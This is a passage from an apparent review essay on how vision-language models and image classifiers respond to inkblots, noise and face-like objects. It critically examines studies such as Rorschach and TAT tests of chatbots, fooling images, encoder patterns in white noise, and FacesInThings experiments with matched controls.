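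Norman's team took only captions from the forum, for ethical reasons, according to a note reproduced by the Association of American Universities (AAU). Norman's website added that the team paired these captions with randomly generated inkblots. Press reports, including *MIT Scientists Create ‘Psychopath’ AI Named Norman* (Kessler, 2018), said instead that Norman was shown gruesome images. If the team's account is right, Norman learned to answer inkblots with descriptions of deaths, and it did the same with Rorschach's cards. The demonstration shows how training text can determine a model's answer when the image contains little information. It provides no evidence about a personality, and Norman's design is much older than that of current VLMs.

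Stokel-Walker showed ChatGPT five of the ten cards. It immediately identified the first as a Rorschach inkblot, explained that such images are ambiguous by design, and said the blot resembled two figures facing each other or a single creature with outstretched wings. When Stokel-Walker pressed it to choose, it settled on a bat or a moth, which are also among the most common human answers to that card. ChatGPT's first response was a good answer to an ambiguous image because it correctly said what the picture was and offered more than one resemblance, although the article treats the naming of the test as spoiling the experiment.

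ChatGPT also gave different answers when Stokel-Walker showed it the same blot twice. Chandril Ghosh, a psychologist quoted in the article, says people would usually stick to their first answer. But two different answers are unsurprising from a chatbot, because chatbots normally choose their words partly at random and a blot has many defensible readings. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of how a model usually responds.

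### Ten cards and three models

Csigó and Cserey (2026), in *Human Shadows in Machine Minds*, gave all ten cards to GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They asked the standard question, "What might it be?", followed it with an inquiry phase, and scored the answers by Exner's rules. GPT-4o responded to the standard question, but the other two did not always name anything specific enough to score. For those two, the researchers switched to a prompt that told them to respond as a human test-taker and say what they saw and what it reminded them of.

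| | GPT-4o | Grok 3 | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Standard | Fallback | Fallback |
| Responses | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| Whole blot | 13 (87%) | 9 (90%) | 4 (20%) |
| Common detail | 2 (13%) | 1 (10%) | 16 (80%) |
| Human movement | 7 (47%) | 3 (30%) | 1 (5%) |
| Pure colour | 1 (7%) | 0 | 5 (25%) |
| Human-related content | 7 (47%) | 5 (50%) | 4 (20%) |

The clearest difference is that Gemini mostly described parts of the blots, while the others described the whole. The fallback prompt can't be the only reason, because Grok received it too. The number of answers may also matter. Grok gave ten answers to ten cards, and someone who names one thing per card has good reason to choose something that covers the whole blot. Gemini averaged two answers per card. Whether a model gives one long answer or two short ones may reflect how a company trained its chatbot to format replies, rather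 than how the model processes images.

Csigó and Cserey ran the test once per model, at each chatbot's default settings. A second run could have given different counts, as Stokel-Walker's repeated card suggests. In a preprint of the same study, Csigó and Cserey (2025) mention an earlier pilot in which GPT-4o took the full test several times and gave thematically consistent answers, but there is no such evidence for the other two models. Grok gave fewer than 14 answers, which is too few to interpret under Exner's rules for human test-takers. The study also had no human comparison group.

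Some answers included what looked like memories. Grok wrote that one card reminded it of "those artsy projects we did in school". The prompt had told Grok to answer as a human and say what the picture reminded it of, so a made-up school memory was a natural way to comply. The answer shows how readily the model adopts a role when asked. It would be more worrying if the researchers had asked only what was in the picture.

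GPT-4o's case is less clear. It had no instruction to act as a human, and the preprint quotes it as saying a card reminded it of "something from my childhood". In the published version, the same card reminds it of bug, butterfly or monster shapes "from childhood stories", which may not be a claim about its own past. The evidence that GPT-4o invented a memory without prompting therefore depends on which quotation is accurate.

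The same transcripts also produced two conflicting interpretations. Csigó and Cserey considered what a clinician would conclude if a person had given these answers, and found features they would associate with paranoia and narcissistic fantasies of power, partly because GPT-4o and Grok mentioned masks, cloaks and costumes. They also gave the transcripts to another model, which they call Anthropic 3.7. It described the answers as harmonious and well regulated, but miscounted GPT-4o's responses. Neither interpretation has been checked against independent evidence, and it is hard to say what evidence would work. Researchers can compare a person's test score with a diagnosis, but chatbots have no equivalent diagnosis.

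GPT-4o's answer to the second card mentioned a duel or a ritual scene. Csigó and Cserey write that softening an aggressive image in this way might suggest a psychological defence in a person. They add that a plainer explanation is that conversational habits and safety rules influence what chatbots write.

The preprint concluded that the models could imitate an "inner world", at least in their language and perception. The published article is more cautious and says that the answers are not evidence of one.

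### Picture stories

Dzega and colleagues used a larger sample. They showed seven TAT cards to 15 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model wrote three stories per card for each of three wordings of the instructions, for a total of 63 stories per model. Every story came from a new conversation, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

Four models scored the stories using SCORS-G, a scale that clinicians use to rate how a storyteller portrays people and relationships. It has eight dimensions, each rated from 1 to 7, with higher scores for healthier or more mature portrayals. On 90 stories that trained people had already rated, the models' scores differed from the human averages by about 0.6 points, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.68.

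The models scored highest, at 6.2 to 6.4, for understanding why people act as they do, the complexity of their characters and a coherent sense of identity. They scored lowest, at 4.9 to 5.5, for handling aggression, self-esteem and moral concerns. Dzega and colleagues write that the models "consistently fail to perceive and regulate aggression", but this seems too strong for scores above the middle of the scale. They suggest that safety training leads models to avoid hostile themes, though they acknowledge that their experiment can't separate this from a lack of ability. The pictures also affected the scores, which were lowest for two cards with themes of danger and isolation, as they tend to be in people.

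Newer and larger models generally scored higher, with GPT-5 at 6.7 and an older Llama model at 5.1. However, all four raters, including GPT-5, were also among the 15 storytellers. They may have given higher scores to stories that resembled their own, which could affect the ranking. The raters' agreement with people on 90 human stories does not rule out this bias.

We can learn little about unsupported readings from a high score on this test, because the instructions require the model to invent what happened before the scene, what the characters feel and how the story ends, none of which can be determined from a single picture. A story that kept to what is visible would probably score badly for complexity. The test measures how well models tell stories about people, and the raters did not score whether the stories misdescribed the pictures.

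The answers may also draw on text about the cards in the models' training data. *AI Through the Human Lens* (2025), which also used the TAT, assumed that memorised answers were less likely because the test's pictures have limited availability online. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPT*, tested this by showing Gemini one of the original cards. Gemini named the test, gave the card's number as 12F and listed common interpretations. Its answer also mentioned GenPT, the researchers' own project, so it evidently had some information about their work besides the picture. This makes the result weaker evidence of memorisation, although information about the project would not by itself identify the card.

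### New blots

Wang and colleagues therefore used image generators to produce 13 new inkblots and 28 new TAT-like scenes, which psychologists and art experts reviewed. They also wrote 97 unfinished sentences for the test-taker to complete. They wanted to measure the psychological state of a character that a model was playing. The model played one of 15 anime characters or one of 15 people with known levels of depression and suicide risk, and completed all three kinds of test. A second model scored the answers and made a diagnosis from the scores.

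The results were modest. Three diagnosing models got the level of depression exactly right for 3 to 6 of the 15 people, compared with 2 for a standard questionnaire. For suicide risk, they were right for 1 to 6, compared with 3. With four levels to choose from, random guesses would be right for about 4 of the 15. The diagnoses drew on stories and sentences as well as blots, so these figures don't show what the blots contributed.

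Wang and colleagues also report that GenPT resisted a bias in the questionnaire. When they told the role-playing model that it was in a confidential counselling room, 88 per cent of the changes in the questionnaire's suicide results were towards lower risk. GenPT showed no such consistent pattern across the diagnosing models. But its depression and suicide results under the new instructions agreed with its original results at about chance level or below. Results that change almost at random will often show no consistent direction, so the lack of a pattern is weak evidence that GenPT resists bias.

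The new blots prevented the models from recalling answers to Rorschach's own cards. But the prompts for the image generator specified ambiguous forms that suggested particular things, such as a bat or moth, a ceremonial mask, or a pelvis. A model that reports a bat in the bat-or-moth blot may have correctly identified what the generator drew.

Random inkblots, which nobody designs to resemble an object, are easy to make. *GOTCHA Password Hackers!* (2013), a proposal for protecting passwords with inkblot puzzles, describes a program that draws 370 ellipses of three sizes at random positions and angles on the left half of a blank image. The program gives each ellipse a random colour and mirrors them all on the right half. CivAI's online demonstration, *Giving AI the Rorschach Test*, also uses randomly generated blots. The model draws a box around each thing it reports, so viewers can judge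 the fit for themselves, but CivAI has not published any scores.

Even with random blots, a model could recognise the type of picture. Symmetrical ink on a white background is enough to suggest a Rorschach test, and "a bat" and "two people dancing" are common answers to such tests in general. The instructions would also affect the answer. CivAI's prompt tells the model to interpret "this Rorschach painting" and to speak in the first person. Under instructions like these, an answer such as "a samurai warrior" is a claim of resemblance, which the user asked for. None of these studies tested whether a model would describe the same blot as a picture of a samurai if someone simply asked what the image contained.

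They also did not establish how well the answers fit the blots. Csigó and Cserey report location, determinants and content but not form quality, so we can't tell whether the models' bats and dancers matched the ink better or worse than people's do. GenPT does include form quality in its formula for clear thinking, which adds points for common and well-fitting answers and subtracts three for each distorted one. But the model that assigns these scores receives only the text of the answers, not the blot, so it can judge whether "two waiters lifting a pot" sounds like a normal answer but not whether anything in the image resembles two waiters.

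New blots are harder to score properly in one respect, because they have no table of earlier answers. Researchers would first have to show the blots to a large group of people and record what they saw and where. They could then compare the models' answers with these records. For the rarer answers, they could ask judges who didn't know whether a person or a model had given each one to rate how well it fit the blot.

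## What image encoders do with random input

When a VLM is given an image of static, its language model receives only the encoder's vectors and the question, so the answer depends heavily on what those vectors contain. Most early research on this studied image classifiers, neural networks that choose one label for a picture from a fixed list. A classifier works much like an encoder, but its final layer computes a score for each label, which the softmax function turns into a probability.

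### Fooling images and DeepDream

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for meaningless images that classifiers would label with high confidence. Their program made random changes to images and kept any change that raised the probability of a label. One version changed pixels separately, so the images still looked like static. Another built images from mathematical functions, which tend to produce stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes.

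Both versions soon produced unrecognisable images that LeNet, a small classifier for handwritten digits, labelled as digits with 99.99 per cent confidence. AlexNet, which had learned 1,000 labels from 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds, its median confidence in the static images was only 22 per cent, although it reached 99 per cent for 45 of the labels. For the patterned images, the median reached 88 per cent after 5,000 rounds.

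Many of the patterned images contained features typical of the label, such as orange on blue for a starfish or red stitching on white for a baseball. A classifier only has to learn what distinguishes a starfish from the 999 other classes, which may be much less than what a whole starfish looks like.

These results show that fooling images exist, but not that ordinary static is likely to be one. The program needed thousands of rounds to find the static labeled "lion", and for most labels it never found a convincing image.

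DeepDream, a technique from Google, also changes an image step by step. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) describes how the program alters an image to strengthen whatever a chosen layer of a network responded to, then repeats the process on the result. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, each round makes it look more like one, and the network responds more strongly in the next. A network trained mostly on pictures of animals filled clouds with animals, and one trained on pictures of places turned pure noise into elaborate scenes. The results show which patterns a network has learned, but the loop can amplify even a very weak response. A VLM encodes an image only once and doesn't alter it.

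White noise may also be a poor guide to inkblots or wood grain, because structured random images have more in common with photographs than white noise does. In *Learning to See by Looking at Noise* (2021), Baradad, Wulff and colleagues trained encoders only on randomly generated images, such as overlapping shapes and artificial textures. They trained a simple classifier on the encoders' vectors for real photographs. With the best mixture of random images, the classifier labelled 40 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 67.5 per cent for an encoder trained on real photographs and 4 per cent for an untrained one. So structured noise shares some of the features that encoders use to recognise photographs.

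### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of classifier becomes almost certain about inputs that are extreme enough. The units in a ReLU network pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As long as the same units stay active, the score for each label k is therefore a linear function of the image x:

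score of k = vₖ · x + aₖ

Here vₖ is a list of weights, one for each pixel value, and aₖ is a constant. Now multiply every pixel value by a number α and keep increasing it. The network has only finitely many combinations of active units, and Hein and colleagues show that beyond some value of α the combination stops changing. From then on, the gap between the top label m and any other label k is

gap = α (vₘ − vₖ) · x + (aₘ − aₖ)

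The first term grows in proportion to α, while the second stays fixed. The softmax probability of the top label depends only on these gaps:

p(m) = 1 / (1 + sum of e^(−gap) over the other labels)

As the gaps between the top label's score and the other scores grow, its probability approaches 1. With two labels, a gap of 0.5 gives a probability of 62 per cent. If the network has no constant terms, multiplying every pixel value by 10 raises the gap to 5 and the probability to 99.3 per cent, although the image looks no more like the label than before.

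The pixel values in a real image can't be scaled up forever, because they have a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up the values in noise images until the classifier was 99.9 per cent confident, then cut off all values outside the valid range. The classifiers still gave more than 95 per cent confidence to at least 98.7 per cent of these images. As the table shows, the classifiers were less confident about slightly blurred noise that the researchers had not scaled up.

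| Classifier's training images | Mean confidence on ordinary test images | On noise | On noise, after training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99% | 46% | 10% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 98% | 72% | 10% |
| Objects, 10 labels (CIFAR-10) | 95% | 83% | 10% |
| Objects, 100 labels (CIFAR-100) | 75% | 61% | 1% |

For the last column, the researchers made half of the training images noise and trained the classifier to give every label the same probability on them. This worked almost perfectly on new noise of the same kind and barely affected accuracy on ordinary images. But small changes to the noise, chosen to raise the classifier's confidence, brought it back up to 98.5 per cent for CIFAR-10. Training on the changes that raised confidence most reduced it to 11 per cent.

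Later work found that strange inputs often make networks less confident. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets with inputs that differed more and more from the training data, for example because of added noise. The predictions tended to drift towards the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. In a classifier with equally common labels, that means roughly equal probabilities. They found that unfamiliar images tend to produce smaller vectors in the later layers, so the network's built-in constants determine the answer. Exceptions included images deliberately altered to mislead the network.

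If VLMs behave the same way, noise would push their answers towards the language prior, which would not necessarily make them cautious. For example, a model that has mostly seen "yes" as the answer when asked whether an object is present would drift towards a confident "yes". This is only a possibility, because Kang and colleagues did not test VLMs.

Many modern encoders use layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that in infinitely wide networks, a single layer normalisation step stops the outputs from growing without limit, and reports the same behaviour in small real networks. This removes the runaway growth in the derivation above, but it doesn't guarantee low confidence. With two labels, a gap of only 5 between their scores still gives 99.3 per cent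 confidence.

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tested newer classifiers on simple inputs, including plain black, white and grey images. It set a confidence threshold that 95 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs would pass. None of the black, white or grey images passed it with a vision transformer, the type of network most VLMs use as an encoder, or with two versions of another network, ConvNeXt. However, one ConvNeXt let through 60.5 per cent of the images in another synthetic test.

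However, two methods that examined the networks' internal vectors did much worse. With both versions of ConvNeXt, they classified every black, white and grey image as ordinary. A blank image can produce low confidence in a classifier and still have internal vectors that these methods can't distinguish from those of a normal photograph. This matters for generative VLMs because the language model receives the encoder's vectors, not a classifier's probabilities.

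### Why a classifier cannot answer "nothing"

Softmax probabilities add up to one, so a classifier with ten labels must give at least one of them 10 per cent or more. The classifier can indicate uncertainty by spreading the probability evenly, but a program that reports only the top label will still print a label such as "lion".

Nguyen and colleagues tried to reduce this false confidence by retraining AlexNet with 9,000 fooling images under a new label for images that show nothing recognisable. Its median confidence in new patterned fooling images fell from 88 to 12 per cent. The same approach failed with the digit classifier, where new images still reached 99.99 per cent confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. The retrained AlexNet also put 45 of 70 recognisable computer-generated pictures under the new label, so it had partly learned to detect a style of image rather than the absence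 of anything recognisable.

CLIP, as noted earlier, has the same limitation when no text on its list fits. Suppose the image is static and the list names five animals. The similarities are 0.23 for "a photo of a lion", 0.21 for "a photo of a bear" and 0.20 for each of the other three. With the same multiplier of 100 as in the earlier example, the lion's score is ahead by 2 in one case and by 3 in the others, so its probability is

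p(lion) = 1 / (1 + e⁻² + 3e⁻³) = 1 / (1 + 0.135 + 0.149) ≈ 0.78

The result would still be 78 per cent if all five similarities were 0.10 higher or lower, because the softmax depends only on the differences between them, not on how well the texts fit overall. The result depends heavily on the multiplier. *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) writes the formula with a division by a constant called the temperature, where a temperature of 0.01 is the same as a multiplier of 100. With a temperature of 0.1, the same similarities would give the lion only 25 per cent.

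SigLIP, by contrast, learned to score each pair of image and text separately. *Language as a Label* (2025) explains that this training does not make the candidate texts compete. All five animals could therefore receive low scores, and a user could treat that as "none of these". CLIP's scores can also be used this way. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that methods based on them were good at rejecting simple synthetic images, but not photographs of objects missing from the list. The scores contain at least some information about whether any label fits, but someone has to set a threshold and check it.

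### The patterns encoders add to white noise

To see what reaches the language model when an image is noise, researchers have to examine the encoder's patch vectors. Lin and colleagues did this for DINO and its successors DINOv2 and DINOv3, three families of self-supervised encoders, which learn from images without labels or captions.

Lin and colleagues gave each encoder a 448×448-pixel image of white noise. They recorded each patch's key, a vector that the last layer uses to set how much other patches draw on that patch. Since the pixels were independent, neighbouring patches were unrelated, so any smooth pattern across their keys had to come from the encoder.

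To find such patterns, the team worked out the directions in which the keys varied most. A direction is a particular weighted combination of the numbers in a vector. Each patch has a coefficient along it, and arranging the coefficients in the positions of the patches gives a map. Moran's I, a standard measure from spatial statistics, tests whether neighbours on the map are alike:

I = average product of neighbouring coefficients / average squared coefficient

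The statistic I is close to 1 when neighbouring coefficients are similar and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Lin and colleagues counted a direction as coherent if I was at least three standard units above the value expected by chance. On a map of 28 by 28 patches, that threshold is about 0.11. The leading directions in DINOv3-B, the medium-sized DINOv3 model, scored between 0.96 and 1.00.

The maps showed a faint top-to-bottom gradient in DINO, patterns aligned with the patch grid in DINOv2, and smooth waves in DINOv3. The paper calls the leading coherent directions the model's pareidolic subspace. The name is an analogy, because the waves and gradients don't depict anything, unlike the letter S that Gosselin and Schyns recovered from people's answers to noise.

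A second measure, the pareidolia index, estimates how much of the response to noise is the same every time. The team fed each encoder eight noise images, averaged the responses to the first four and to the last four, and compared the averages:

index = (average of responses 1–4) · (average of responses 5–8) / average squared size of a response

Whatever is specific to one noise image mostly cancels out. An index of 1 would mean that the encoder responds identically to all noise images, and an index of 0 would mean that its responses to them have nothing in common.

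The same directions matter for real photographs. In DINOv2-B, 8 per cent of the directions account for 53 per cent of the variance between patches, and in DINOv3-B, 2 per cent account for 65 per cent. This affects programs that find objects by grouping patches with similar keys, such as TokenCut, which draws a box around the object it finds. The table shows how often that box matched a real object well enough to count as correct.

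| Encoder | Pareidolia index | Correct boxes | Correct boxes after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-B | 0.20 | 68.7% | not applied |
| DINOv2-B | 0.75 | 47.7% | 65.4% |
| DINOv3-B | 0.96 | 42.5% | 68.1% |

On 50 images of pure noise, TokenCut drew the same box every time with DINOv3-B and 46 times with DINOv2-B. With DINO-B, the boxes varied with the noise. When Lin and colleagues added DINOv3-B's pattern to DINO-B's keys, DINO-B's results fell to about DINOv3-B's level. Shuffling the pattern across the patches lowered the results as much, so the harm came from how much of the variance the pattern took up, not from its shape.

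### The role of training, and a correction

The cause appears to be a patch-level training loss. DINO uses an image-level loss, which trains it to match its summary vectors for different crops of the same picture. DINOv2 and DINOv3 add a patch-level loss, which trains them to predict the features of hidden patches from the visible ones. Across 24 self-supervised encoders, the index ranged from 0.48 to 0.96 for those with a patch-level loss and from 0.08 to 0.24 for those without.

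Since these encoders differed in other ways too, Lin and colleagues trained two small models that differed only in the patch-level loss. The model trained with the loss had a much higher index within ten passes through the data, and its index stayed higher. When they took an encoder already trained with the loss and continued training it without the loss, its index fell. In the families they traced layer by layer, the pattern formed in the early and middle layers with or without the patch-level loss, but it faded towards the final layers only in encoders trained without it.

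The researchers suggest that predicting hidden patches teaches an encoder strong expectations about what patches contain, and that these expectations show up when the image contains no evidence. This resembles the strong-prior account of human hallucination. Their experiments show that the loss keeps the pattern strong, but they don't show that the waves represent expectations about content. The loss also doesn't make an encoder worse overall. In the pair of small models, the one with the patch-level loss classified 69.7 per cent of images correctly, compared with 66.3 per cent for the other.

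The correction, called Pareidolic Subspace Calibration, needs no training. It measures the coherent directions on a single noise image and shrinks each one until its variance on that image equals the median variance of the remaining directions. If a direction has 100 times the median variance, the method divides its coefficients by 10. The method then applies the same adjustment to every photograph.

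Calibration improved all six DINOv2 and DINOv3 models on all nine datasets. The largest gain in object discovery was from 27.0 to 58.7 per cent. In video segmentation, DINOv3-L's score rose from 18.6 to 78.5 on a 100-point measure of overlap. Shrinking the same number of randomly chosen directions did not help.

But calibration made no difference for a simple classifier or segmentation layer trained on DINOv3-B's vectors. This suggests a trained layer can learn to work around the pattern. The projector in a VLM is also a trained layer, so the pattern may do less damage there than in programs that compare the vectors directly.

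### From the encoder to the answer

Lin and colleagues did not test any VLM's answers, and none of the 24 encoders was trained on captions the way CLIP and SigLIP were. So their results don't show that the waves in DINOv3 cause a model to report a face in static.

*SHIELD* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence of a link between an encoder's response to noise and a VLM's answers. The researchers gave LLaVA-1.5 random noise and asked whether various objects were in the image. It often answered "yes", especially for common things such as cars, chairs and tables. They attribute this to the encoder, which they think represents objects common in its training data whatever the input. But the language model may also be biased towards common objects or towards answering "yes", so these answers alone don't show which part of the model is responsible.

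Their correction is better evidence because it changes only the encoder's output. They averaged the encoder's vectors over 32 noise images and subtracted the result from the vectors for each real picture. On 500 photographs, adding this step to two other corrections reduced the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 40.4 to 36.6 per cent. The step adds little computation because the average can be computed once and reused.

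The reduction suggests that something in the encoder's usual response to noise contributes to false objects in captions, at least in this older model. However, the reduction is small, and 36.6 per cent of the captions still mentioned an absent object with all three corrections. Subtracting an average could also help for reasons unrelated to imagined objects, such as removing a constant component that makes all patches look alike. Comparing the noise average with one taken from ordinary photographs would help to show whether noise is special. Researchers could separate the encoder's contribution from the language prior by asking the same questions about noise, about a blank image and with no image at all.

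## Faces in objects: tests with matched controls

The waves that Lin and colleagues found come from the encoder and appear even in pure noise. A picture of an electrical socket that looks like a face, by contrast, does contain shapes arranged like eyes and a mouth. A model that answers "human" may be responding to those shapes, or it may give the same answer to a bare patch of wall. To find out which, researchers need a control image, a version of the picture without the face-like pattern.

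### FacesInThings

Much of this research uses FacesInThings, a collection of about 5,000 photographs of objects that look like faces, introduced in *Seeing Faces in Things* (2024). Hamilton, Stent and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a set of 5.85 billion captioned web images, for phrases such as "accidental faces", and removed pictures with real human or animal faces. According to MIT CSAIL's *AI pareidolia*, they began with about 20,000 candidates, and Hamilton's mother did much of the labelling.

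Annotators drew a box around each face and answered several questions about it. They rated 69 per cent of the faces as easy to spot, 17 per cent as medium and 14 per cent as hard. About a quarter of the faces look human, 21 per cent look like animals and another 21 per cent like cartoon characters. The rest look like robots, aliens or something else.

According to the annotations, 53 per cent of the faces are there by design. If a designer gave a toaster a smile, a model that reports a face on it is describing the toaster correctly. The team also used CLIP to match images to the search phrases, so the collection may not be a neutral test of CLIP.

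One person rated how hard each face was to spot. Villani and Maiello (2026), in *The strength of face pareidolia varies across images*, checked these ratings with seven people, using 25 pictures of each difficulty and 25 controls. As the rated difficulty rose, people found fewer faces, took longer and rated the faces as less face-like. The face-likeness ratings had an average correlation of 0.70 between people, so they largely agreed on which pictures looked most like faces, though some consistently gave higher ratings than others. A test that only records whether a picture "contains a face" doesn't measure these differences between pictures and between people.

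Ordinary face detectors miss most of these faces. Hamilton and colleagues tested two versions of RetinaFace, a leading detector trained on photographs of people, then gave it extra training on different kinds of faces. The table shows average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the annotated faces and makes fewer false detections.

| Extra training | MobileNet version | ResNet50 version |
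|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 2.8 |
| Human faces | 9.8 | 3.6 |
| Animal faces | 16.7 | 15.4 |
| Faces in objects | 33.9 | 27.1 |
| Animal faces and faces in objects | 36.4 | 31.7 |

Hamilton and colleagues write that animal faces closed about half of the gap between training on human faces and training on faces in objects. This is true of the ResNet50 version, but in the MobileNet version they closed only 29 per cent of it. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that people may see faces in things partly because our ancestors needed to spot animals. The experiment can't test this explanation directly, but it shows that a detector trained on more varied faces also responds to more face-like objects.

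### Why some random images look more like faces

Hamilton and colleagues also proposed two mathematical models to explain why people don't see faces everywhere. In one, a face has four regions, for the left eye, right eye, nose and mouth. An image contains features that look like each of these, scattered at random. Each region contains an average of λ features of each kind. The observer sees a face if every region contains exactly one feature of the right kind and none of the other three.

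The probability of exactly one right feature in a region is λe^(−λ), and the probability of no wrong ones is e^(−3λ). Multiplying these gives λe^(−4λ) for one region, so for all four

p(face) = λ⁴e^(−16λ)

When λ is 0.05, about one image in 356,000 will look like a face. The rate rises to about one in 14,000 at 0.25, then falls to about one in 9 million at 1. It peaks at exactly 0.25, where each region contains one feature of any kind on average. Simpler images usually lack part of the face, while busier ones have too many features in the wrong places.

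The other model treats an image as a sum of patterns, from coarse to fine, each with a random strength. A face requires a particular strength a for each pattern, give or take some tolerance γ. If the random strengths have a standard deviation of σ, the likelihood of a match for one pattern is

p(match) = 1/√(2π(σ² + γ²)) × e^(−a²/(2(σ² + γ²)))

This is highest when σ² + γ² equals a², so the noise should vary about as strongly as the face requires. The likelihood for the whole face is the product of the likelihoods for all the patterns. The researchers assumed that a face has strong coarse patterns and weak fine ones, whereas white noise is equally strong at every scale, so it has far too much fine detail.

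The researchers tested the prediction by showing people noise images with different amounts of fine detail and asking how many faces they saw in each, from zero to nine. On average, people reported the most faces at a medium level of detail, and the peak was at about the same level even for those who reported few faces. The detectors with extra training also found the most faces in noise of medium complexity. So a model that reports no faces in television static might still report them in blotchier noise.

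### Which training produces pareidolia

In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) trained five networks of the same design on different tasks. One learned to recognise 1,714 people, another to sort objects into 423 categories, and a third to do both. The fourth learned the object categories but treated all faces as one class, and the fifth learned the individual people but treated all objects as one class. Gupta and Dobs did not train any of them on faces in objects.

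They compared the networks with Wardle and colleagues' recordings of brain responses to human faces, illusory faces and similar objects. They calculated how much the brain's responses differed for every pair of pictures and how much each network's did, then correlated the two sets of differences. The correlation peaked at 0.13 to 0.14 for the three networks that had learned object categories, and at 0.07 to 0.08 for the other two. Those two separated real faces sharply from everything else and barely treated illusory faces as similar to real ones.

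Gupta and Dobs then covered small areas of each illusory face to see which ones made a network classify it as a face. In the network that had learned both people and object categories, 72 per cent of the pixels around the "eyes" counted towards "face". In the other four networks, the figure was 42 to 52 per cent, and the eyes counted about as much towards "object", or more. People also rely heavily on the eyes when they see a face in an object.

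The evidence is limited to one network for each kind of training and 32 illusory faces. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, learning to recognise people as well as objects did not improve the overall match with the brain. But together with the animal-face result, the study suggests that varied training makes a network more likely to respond to face-like objects than training on human faces alone does. VLM encoders learn from very varied images, so they may well respond to these objects too, though that would not show that a VLM's answer depends on the face-like shapes.

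### Comparing each face with its controls

In the revised version of *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen and colleagues tested six models: three small generative VLMs (LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM), two versions of CLIP, and a vision transformer (ViT) trained on images without text. Each model classified small crops from FacesInThings as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other.

For the main comparison, the team chose 400 pictures in which the annotators had seen a face but not a human one. They cropped the face-like region of each picture and made three controls. The first was a patch of background from the same picture that didn't overlap any annotated face. The second was the face-like region cut into an 8-by-8 grid of tiles and shuffled, which kept the colours and textures but broke up the face. The third was a patch filled with the region's average colour.

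The measure they calculated is called pareidolic selectivity:

selectivity = share of regions called "human" − share of controls called "human"

Both shares must come from the same model with the same prompt wording. If a model labels 60 per cent of the regions and 10 per cent of the backgrounds "human", its selectivity against backgrounds is 50 percentage points. A selectivity near zero means the model uses that label about as often without the face-like pattern as with it.

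The table shows how often each model answered "human" when the categories came with short definitions, such as "a human face".

| Model | Face-like region | Background | Scrambled region | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0% | 12.2% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2% | 51.5% | 59.0% | 100.0% |
| SmolVLM | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (smaller) | 18.8% | 28.2% | 86.0% | 31.0% |
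| CLIP ViT-L/14 (larger) | 43.8% | 50.5% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| ViT-B/16 (no text) | 5.0% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 0.5% |

The controls show that LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL had similar results in the first column for different reasons. LLaVA-1.5 rarely answered "human" when the face-like pattern was removed, and never did for a plain colour. Its selectivity against backgrounds was 46.8 points (95 per cent confidence interval 41.2 to 52.2). Qwen2-VL answered "human" as often for the backgrounds alone as for the images with face-like patterns, and every time for the plain colours.

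Qwen2-VL's answers did vary with the pictures. Across the whole collection, it answered "human" for 75 per cent of the regions that annotators saw as human-like and 51 per cent of the others. It also recognised all 400 photographs of real faces. A plausible explanation is that "human" is its default answer to this question, and that it gives another answer only when the picture clearly shows something else, which a plain patch does not.

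SmolVLM almost never labelled an object human, although it correctly labelled 93 per cent of the real faces. Its selectivity against backgrounds was only 4.5 points, partly because its criterion was strict. Signal detection sensitivity (d′), calculated from the percentages, is about 1.1 for SmolVLM and 1.4 for LLaVA-1.5, a much smaller difference than their selectivity suggests. The SmolVLM figure is rough because the model labelled only one background human. A model can therefore have low selectivity because it rarely labels anything human or because it does so indiscriminately.

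The backgrounds were imperfect controls. Forty were mostly white padding from the edge of the image, and an object detector, YOLOv8, found a person in 26. But leaving out either group changed the results by no more than about two points. YOLOv8 detected a person in 6.25 per cent of the face-like regions and 6.5 per cent of the backgrounds. Without the backgrounds for comparison, the first figure could be mistaken for mild pareidolia.

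### Free descriptions and missing images

Chen and colleagues instructed the generative models to answer in one word and to choose the best category if uncertain, so the models could indicate that a patch was blank only by choosing "other". The researchers therefore also asked them to "describe this image in a few words" for 20 plain patches and 20 scrambled regions.

SmolVLM described all 20 plain patches as a solid colour. LLaVA-1.5 usually got the colour right but called the patch a wall. Qwen2-VL described a person in all 20 and never mentioned the patch's colour. It gave only four different answers, typically describing a person in a room with a white wall and a window. The forced choice was therefore not the only cause of Qwen2-VL's "human" answers to plain patches.

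For the scrambled regions, by contrast, all three models mostly described mosaics, collages, patterns or objects, and Qwen2-VL mentioned a face or person in only one of the 20. When it had to choose a category, it had labelled 59 per cent of such regions human. So the forced choice produced many claims about scrambled regions that the model would probably not have made in an open-ended description.

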